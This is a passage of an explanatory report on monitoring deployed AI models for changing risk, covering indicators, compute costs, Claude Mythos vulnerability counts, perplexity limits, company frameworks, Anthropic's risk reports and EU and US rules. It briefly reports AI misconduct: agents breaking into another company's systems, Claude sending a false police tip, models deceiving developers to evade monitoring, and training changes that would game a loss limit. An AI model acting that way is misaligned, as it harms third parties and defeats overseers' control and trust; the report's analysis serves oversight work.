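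A KRI also gives no further warning once a model has passed its threshold, such as 60% on Cybench, however capable the next model is. The developer then needs a harder test and new estimates of what success on it would mean. Campos and colleagues add that after deployment, developers can use indicators closer to real harm, such as incidents found in their logs. If incidents exceed a threshold, the original risk model was probably too optimistic, and the developer should add safeguards even if capability scores have not changed.

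Companies currently decide how much risk they will accept, usually without stating the amount. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to decide, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That standard is easier to enforce than a similar one for AI misuse, because aircraft fly millions of hours a year and crashes are hard to hide.

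### When the risk changes but the model does not

Better tools, more capable attackers and stronger defences can all change the risk from a model even if the model itself stays the same. Repeating a capability test would detect the effect of better tools if the testers used them too, but it would not detect the other two changes.

Falling costs may matter even more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, much faster than the average rate, which would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

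Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work by Epoch AI researchers in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which they fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. None of these figures covers hacking or biology, so applying them to misuse means assuming that costs in those areas fall at a similar rate.

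Suppose a criminal has $1,000 to spend, and each attempt at an attack uses $100 of computing and has a 0.5% chance of success. Ten attempts give the criminal about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If the price of computing falls to a thirteenth of its original level a year later, the same money pays for 130 attempts and the chance rises to about 48%. The chance per attempt is unchanged, and so is the model's score on any capability test. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody blocks the criminal after the first few, which is why limits on repeated attempts can be a valuable defence.

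Capabilities also become harder to contain as models become cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on several general measures. If the same lag holds for dangerous capabilities, people could get similar help on their own computers within about a year, outside the reach of a provider's filters and account bans. Defenders can also use the cheaper models to search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it. It is hard to predict from prices alone whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

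### Claude Mythos and the count of software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, for securing their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits. Restricting access kept exposure low even though the model was unusually capable, and a capability score alone would not have reflected that restriction.

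Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, and its release had not led to a catastrophe. In its June review, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and distinguished the ability to find a flaw in software from the ability to develop an exploit, a way to use a flaw that is already known.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index for exploits and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The critics had partly been comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good. The version that Glasswing participants received was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks in those comparisons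 were also close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

The seven-month estimate measures capability relative to past progress and can't be converted into a number of attacks or an amount of damage. One of the newer benchmarks behind it, ExploitGym, switches off standard security protections, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed on a computer that has them. Still, the estimate suggests that defenders had less time to prepare than they would have expected from the trend.

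Evidence about finding flaws was less clear because no suitable benchmark was available. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) recorded for 21 organisations. It was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May. But the organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, and a company that searches four times as much code could find 3.6 times as many flaws without a better tool.

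One test came closer to holding the effort constant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, so there may have been little left to find, and the result could be very different for neglected software. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main advantages of Mythos Preview were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

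By mid-November the surge had spread well beyond those 21 organisations. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

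The number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from 700 (1.4% of 50,000) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000), even before the end of the year. If AI had mostly found obscure flaws that no attacker cared about, the exploited share should have fallen, but it held steady.

A doubling in the number of exploited flaws doesn't mean that harm has doubled. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million computers, and each counts once. If the number of criminals hasn't changed, they may just have more flaws to choose from without attacking more victims. The number of recorded flaws is an even worse measure of harm, because nearly all of them were in the software before anyone recorded them. Finding and fixing a flaw makes the software safer, so risk can fall as the count rises.

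The exploited share could also be too low. Attackers have had less time to use flaws recorded in November than those recorded in January, and some attacks go unnoticed. Suppose 100 of this month's flaws will eventually be exploited but only 20 have been so far. The other 80 count as unexploited for now, and recent flaws make up a large proportion of a fast-growing total.

Whether the discoveries reduce the risk depends largely on how quickly people repair the software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the maintainers, so about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be minor or newly reported, but an attacker who finds the same flaw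 can still use it until users install a fix.

Estimating the effect of Mythos Preview on harm requires knowing the losses from attacks, how many attacks used AI, and how many would have happened anyway. The vulnerability figures provide none of these. They are more useful as external key risk indicators (KRIs), because a rise in the number of exploited flaws is a good reason to repair software faster, whether or not a particular model caused it.

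### Can perplexity stand in for capability?

These methods are slow, expensive or uncertain, so a single number that every developer already calculates would be attractive. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the measure uses the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

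log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.15, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better.

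According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability, and no one could have predicted from log-perplexity alone that mathematics would improve at 0.76.

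Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for evolving limits that a developer could pass only by showing that it had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In the terms of Campos and colleagues, perplexity would be the key risk indicator (KRI) and the monitoring milestone would be the key control indicator (KCI).

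Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), agreeing that loss is an excellent research tool and publishing Anthropic's own figures. But loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions through rewards for good results.

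The table shows how much this can matter, using OpenAI models' scores on a composite measure of capability that Anthropic uses. The scores come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, and from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
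| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. These models are old, but developers still use reinforcement learning, so there is no obvious reason to expect ranking models by loss to be more reliable now.

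Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily evade a limit on loss by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z and so assigns it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text would give the model infinite perplexity, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as a change in how the model divides text into tokens.

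Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, the risk that the indicator was supposed to control could rise even while the indicator stayed within its limit.

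Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still support the proposal because they consider a slowdown urgent and expect that companies could amend an imperfect standard once they had agreed to one. But they think a limit on loss would not be sufficient, because existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if someone lifted or broke it. They note that Pachocki had already acknowledged several weaknesses in the proposal, including the difficulty of comparing companies and its neglect of progress outside pretraining.

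The disagreement is partly about whether loss should be used to limit progress or to measure capability. A limit on loss could slow progress even if loss is only a rough guide to capability. But loss is a poor way to compare the capabilities of two models that have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

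Those additions would fix much of the problem with measuring capability, but they would not measure exposure or the state of the world's defences. Pretraining loss also does not reflect safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has added classifiers and is open to anyone. The classifiers lower the risk by making harmful answers less likely, while open access raises it by adding many more users. Because the two models have the same loss, it cannot show which effect is larger.

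## What do companies and regulators require to be monitored?

Developers of the most advanced AI models largely decide for themselves what to monitor after release. Twelve of them have published safety frameworks, which are company policies for finding catastrophic risks and keeping them acceptably low. In December 2025 SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

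The companies did especially badly on monitoring conditions outside the model. One criterion is whether a company tracks changes in the level of risk that come from outside the model, such as from new tools that criminals attach to it. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion, while Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after deployment.

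| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that companies could score much higher by adopting commitments that at least one company has already made. The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because other industries already have governance models to copy. Even the best commitments on risk analysis reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds use terms that can't be measured, such as "severe". Without a measurable threshold, nobody can tell when a key risk indicator (KRI) is too high, even if the company tracks it for years.

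The criteria follow the framework of Campos and colleagues, which also came from SaferAI, so a low score partly means that a company did not write down what SaferAI recommends. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring takes judgement, and that they scored whether companies had made written commitments, not the quality of those commitments or what companies do.

A company's monitoring can differ greatly from what its framework promises. When the study came out, Anthropic had the best score of the twelve, but its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for seven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Nobody could have learned this from the framework. A score could also be too low, since a company may monitor its models closely without promising to.

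Since the study, Anthropic has rewritten its framework, so its 34% describes a policy that is no longer in force. California's SB 53 has also taken effect, in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also discourage companies from making strong commitments, since they can be fined for breaking them.

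### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy originally required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, or stop. It also required new tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late in the policy's first year. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests.

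Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that some of the safeguards it had planned for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, that governments had been slow to act, and that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies might have settled the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

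Anthropic has replaced the old promise with regular risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) requires one every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers all public models, plus any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

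A report has to include:

- the ways in which the models could cause a catastrophe
- evidence about what the models can do and how they behave
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains after the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify it
- notable changes in the safeguards since the last report, including temporary lapses

The last item makes the reports a form of post-deployment monitoring, because a company has to keep checking a model after release to report that its safeguards have lapsed.

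Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both requirements depend on the model itself, so the policy would not require an extra analysis if the use of an existing model tripled, or if someone published a tool that made it much more useful to criminals. Because of the coverage date, about seven months could pass before a report had to cover such a change (the longest interval between reports plus 30 days).

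The policy does use some information from outside the company. Anthropic commits to using threat intelligence and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks. It has to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' only if it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to that risk.

### Thresholds that move

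The risk reports still refer to capability thresholds, and Anthropic has revised two of them since February. One covered AI that could "significantly help" with new biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to AI that could replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. According to The Next Web, the August risk report states that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that the models did not meet the old one.

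Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. That may be true, since a model can help a weapons team with paperwork without making a weapon more likely. But if two reports both conclude "threshold not reached", a reader who compares only those conclusions would miss a real increase in capability between them.

The other revised threshold concerns automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the threshold would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

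In July the company clarified that the threshold is not crossed if progress stays constant or slows, even if it would have been far slower without AI, because the trend may simply continue. AI could therefore be doing most of the research while the indicator showed nothing unusual, if something else, such as a shortage of chips, was holding progress back.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically has not. thezvi thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about which models to release have been good so far. The objection to this flexibility is that a commitment made in advance is worth little if the company rewrites it when it becomes inconvenient.

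### What the August 2026 report disclosed

The second risk report appeared on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. Its most striking disclosure was the lapse on the contractors' platforms. The February report came out during the lapse but did not treat those platforms as a source of risk.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

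This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used the platforms for an obvious weapons project. Its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed, because staff read only the ones it flagged. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised the actual risk, but concludes that other lapses like it are now more likely to exist.

The company retroactively changed its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low" because it had learned more about its own safeguards, although no model had changed. A monitoring system can therefore report a low risk for months because it doesn't cover the area where the safeguards have failed.

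After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in the same platforms to obtain an access key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological questions. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

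Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The incidents therefore affected the rating by lowering the company's confidence in its own reasoning, rather than through a calculation.

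Labels like these are hard to use because readers can't tell whether "low" means a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million, and nobody can say how large the increase from "very low" was. The reports contain much more information about what went wrong than about the size of the risk.

### Who checks the reports?

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions would keep an outside safety researcher from judging its conclusions. The company's own leaders and oversight bodies decide whether both conditions hold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review, but it had not requested one for the August report.

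METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed parts of the reports anyway, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

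METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry for a company that considers fast progress dangerous, though withholding the material also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, so the public has an independent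 verdict but must mostly take it on trust.

Anthropic also asked Claude to review the draft and gave it access to internal documents and message channels. In its 24-minute review, Claude called the section on misalignment candid overall, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered informative. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Such a review may help find omissions, but it is not independent, because the section was about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

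Williams and Freund assessed the new policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. They were rather negative about it at first and became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was the loss of the pause commitment, because a pause would have publicly signalled that a company considered the risk serious. A report that admits to a high risk while justifying the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing risk reports in return.

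However, they think it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, since the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They prefer an honest account of constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. They also value the coverage of internal models, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

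The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He was initially sceptical of the reports, but by August he had come to value them because they revealed alarming things the company did not have to disclose. He still objected that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats and that its coverage date was a month old, which is a long time when models change so fast. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that it would notice a badly behaving model, because it had overlooked open internet access in its own security tests.

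The August report shows that these reports can reveal problems, including problems with earlier reports. But the company could disclose the problems only because it had found them, and it chose to describe them. A company with worse monitoring would have had fewer to disclose, so comparing companies by the number of failures they disclose would tend to make the ones that monitor most thoroughly look worse.

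### What makes OpenAI and Google DeepMind reassess a model?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every new frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to an existing model if the company changes the conditions of deployment so much that the earlier assessment no longer fits, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights or adding a significant new feature. An incremental update needs a new assessment if it unexpectedly raises the model's capabilities.

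This is broader than a rule about new models and would cover an assistant that gained access to a new tool. But these are all changes that OpenAI makes or finds in its own products. They don't include a rise in the number of users or a new criminal technique.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is approaching one of these levels. It assesses the risk before the first release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The trigger for an assessment is again mostly a new or improved model, although SaferAI scored this framework highest for tracking risk outside the model.

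The companies have a practical reason to prefer triggers of this kind. Their engineers know when a new version is ready, but they may not know when attackers have become more skilled. A rule that requires a reassessment when "the threat changes" therefore works only if someone keeps monitoring the threat.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

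The safety chapter divides the evidence about a risk by where it comes from:

| Part of the Code | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.1, model-independent information | Evidence that does not come from testing the model | Incident databases, market analysis, forecasts, interviews with experts |
| Measure 3.2, model evaluations | Tests of what the model can do and tends to do | Benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies |
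| Measure 3.5, post-market monitoring | Evidence from the model in use | User feedback, privacy-preserving logs, bug bounties, searches of public forums |

Developers then use the evidence to model how harm could occur (Measure 3.3) and to estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). The advantage of keeping the sources separate is that a developer that has never looked at incident data cannot satisfy the Code by running more benchmarks, and one whose logs show little misuse in a given month must still check what criminals are doing elsewhere. Most of the company frameworks scored poorly on this external tracking.

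However, Measure 3.1 of the Code requires only that a developer match its search effort to the risk, and the methods it lists are examples from which the developer can choose. One company could therefore comply with a team that investigates criminal markets, and another with an occasional literature review.

Measure 1.2 sets out when to look again. Throughout a model's life, developers have to run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points that they define in advance. The Code suggests basing these on:

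- time
- the computing power used in training
- the stage of development
- who has access to the model
- the computing power available when the model runs
- affordances, which include the tools and permissions that the model has

The list covers much more than changes to the model's weights. For the pharmacy's assistant, a national launch would change who has access, and connecting it to the prescription system would change its affordances. If the lighter tests, the monitoring or a serious incident raises concern, the developer has to widen the assessment or do a full one.

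A full assessment is always necessary before release. Afterwards, Measure 7.6 requires a new one, and an updated report to the EU's AI Office, if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code gives these examples:

- A condition has occurred that the developer had said in advance would undermine its case.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power.
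- The way people use the model, or the systems that contain it, have changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, for instance because better testing methods now exist.

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before the change reaches the market. Otherwise it must finish within a "reasonable" time after learning of the problem. An incident at one company can therefore oblige another with similar models to reassess. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a developer with comparable agents would have had reason to ask whether its own assessment still held.

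Developers also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. This exemption makes more sense for a rule about drift in the model than for one about risk, because it removes the scheduled check even if the world around the model has changed. Developers must still reassess if use changes materially, but they have to notice the change without a scheduled check.

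The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

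Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this works. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the Code requires developers to publish summaries only if they are necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The regulator may therefore get more information about a model than Anthropic's public risk reports contain, and the public may get less.

### Rules aimed mainly at performance

Older regulations mostly address whether a system still works. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is Article 72, which covers "high-risk" systems. The Act defines these by their use, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit or controlling a medical device. Many of them are simple predictive models.

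Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the system. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. A company that sells a hiring tool would have to watch for declining accuracy and for signs that the tool had begun to treat one group of applicants unfairly. It would not have to estimate whether the spread of such tools was harming the job market.

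The duty has no practical effect until the Act's high-risk rules apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. The maker of a hiring tool therefore has more than a year before the Act requires it to monitor the tool's accuracy, although the EU can already fine the developer of a general-purpose model for neglecting catastrophic risks.

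Medical device rules also limit how a manufacturer may respond once it has found drift. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If every retraining needed one, a hospital could be left with a declining model for months. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

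According to the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a breast-screening system might expect clinics to update their mammography machines. Its plan could allow retraining on images from the updated machines, as long as the retrained model matches the original's accuracy on a fixed test set and does no worse for any age group. If the retrained model fails either condition, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

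The plan forces the manufacturer to decide what counts as good enough before it has a new model to sell. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It works as a response to drift only if someone is looking for drift, and few of the registered AI tools that Dolin and colleagues discuss had a plan to look for it. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so it could not permit a screening tool to start recommending treatment, where the same level of accuracy could lead to much more harm.

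Banks have the longest experience with monitoring models. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on "model risk" for the models that banks use to price loans, predict defaults and detect fraud. They defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. Misuse here meant relying on a model for a purpose it was not built for, such as using a mortgage score to approve credit cards. The regulators expected banks to validate a model before use, monitor it afterwards, compare its predictions with actual outcomes and have people other than its developers challenge it.

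The definition includes consequences as well as errors, so a bank has reason to check a model used for decisions about billions of dollars more often than one used to schedule staff. But these consequences are mainly losses to the bank. If a scoring model rejects good customers, the bank counts its own lost profit but not the harm to those customers, unless another law protects them.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced this guidance with a version that gives banks more freedom to match their effort to a model's importance. The new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. A US bank therefore has detailed guidance for monitoring a model that predicts loan defaults, whose errors it can count within a year or so. It has no such guidance for a customer-service agent, whose errors are harder to recognise,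 although the bank's general duty to manage risk still applies to both.

Performance rules are still useful because they require things that a company can measure and an inspector can check. Nobody can check in the same way whether a developer has correctly estimated the chance of a biological attack. Performance rules also cover much of the risk from a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, since most of the harm there comes from wrong predictions.

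### Duties to report incidents

Several laws require companies to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. The deadlines differ a good deal.

| Rule | Who must report | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
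| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest cases |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incident | 72 hours |

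The duty in Article 73, like the one in Article 72, has little practical effect until the high-risk rules start. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Under the EU Code, the first report can be short. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after it is resolved.

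California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This exception matters most for early warning because it covers dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt.

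The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably would not have had to be reported in California, since it injured nobody and deceived the police rather than Anthropic. It is less clear whether the break-ins during security tests qualify under the EU Code, which counts cyberattacks among serious breaches but does not specify how much damage makes a breach serious. If companies report only the cases that clearly qualify, the authorities will learn about disasters but about few of the near misses that could help prevent them.

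California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state does not have to publish these summaries. Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's risk reports broadly consistent with California's requirement and with the reports that the EU Code requires. Much of what looks voluntary in Anthropic's policy may therefore be required in some form.

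The deadlines in the EU Code and in California start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that never looks for incidents has nothing to report and misses no deadline. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August. Under a 15-day rule, a report at the end of August would have been on time, seven months after the event. Shortening the limit to three days would have brought the report forward by less than two weeks, whereas searching the logs in February could have brought it forward by six months.

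## Which designs combine drift monitoring with risk assessment?

A company can report every incident on time without knowing whether its systems have become more dangerous. Knowing this requires turning signals from the system into a judgement about harm, and most monitoring methods do only part of that. Error monitors miss harm that nobody can score. Key risk indicators, key control indicators and the EU Code's triggers still rely on the developer to estimate the risk. Several proposals try to specify every step from signal to decision, but few have been tested on a real deployment.

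### Inferring risk from behaviour

In November 2026 Banerjee and Raju proposed CENTRY, a program that would monitor another AI system using only that system's inputs and outputs. CENTRY could also change the system's set-up, for example by cutting off a source of documents, but it could not dictate the system's answers.

CENTRY divides the system's risk among three sources:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

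Hardware counts as a source of risk because more computing power lets a system plan further ahead. Each source has a budget, which is the most risk it may contribute. CENTRY checks each budget separately because a system could stay within the total even if bad data exceeded its budget, as long as hardware was far enough under its own.

Nobody can measure these three risks directly, so CENTRY treats them as hidden states and estimates them from the system's behaviour. They change slowly, while a separate, faster state follows the conversation of the moment. The aim is to distinguish one odd exchange from a lasting problem. CENTRY repeats the same steps for every exchange:

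1. It predicts how the exchange will go.
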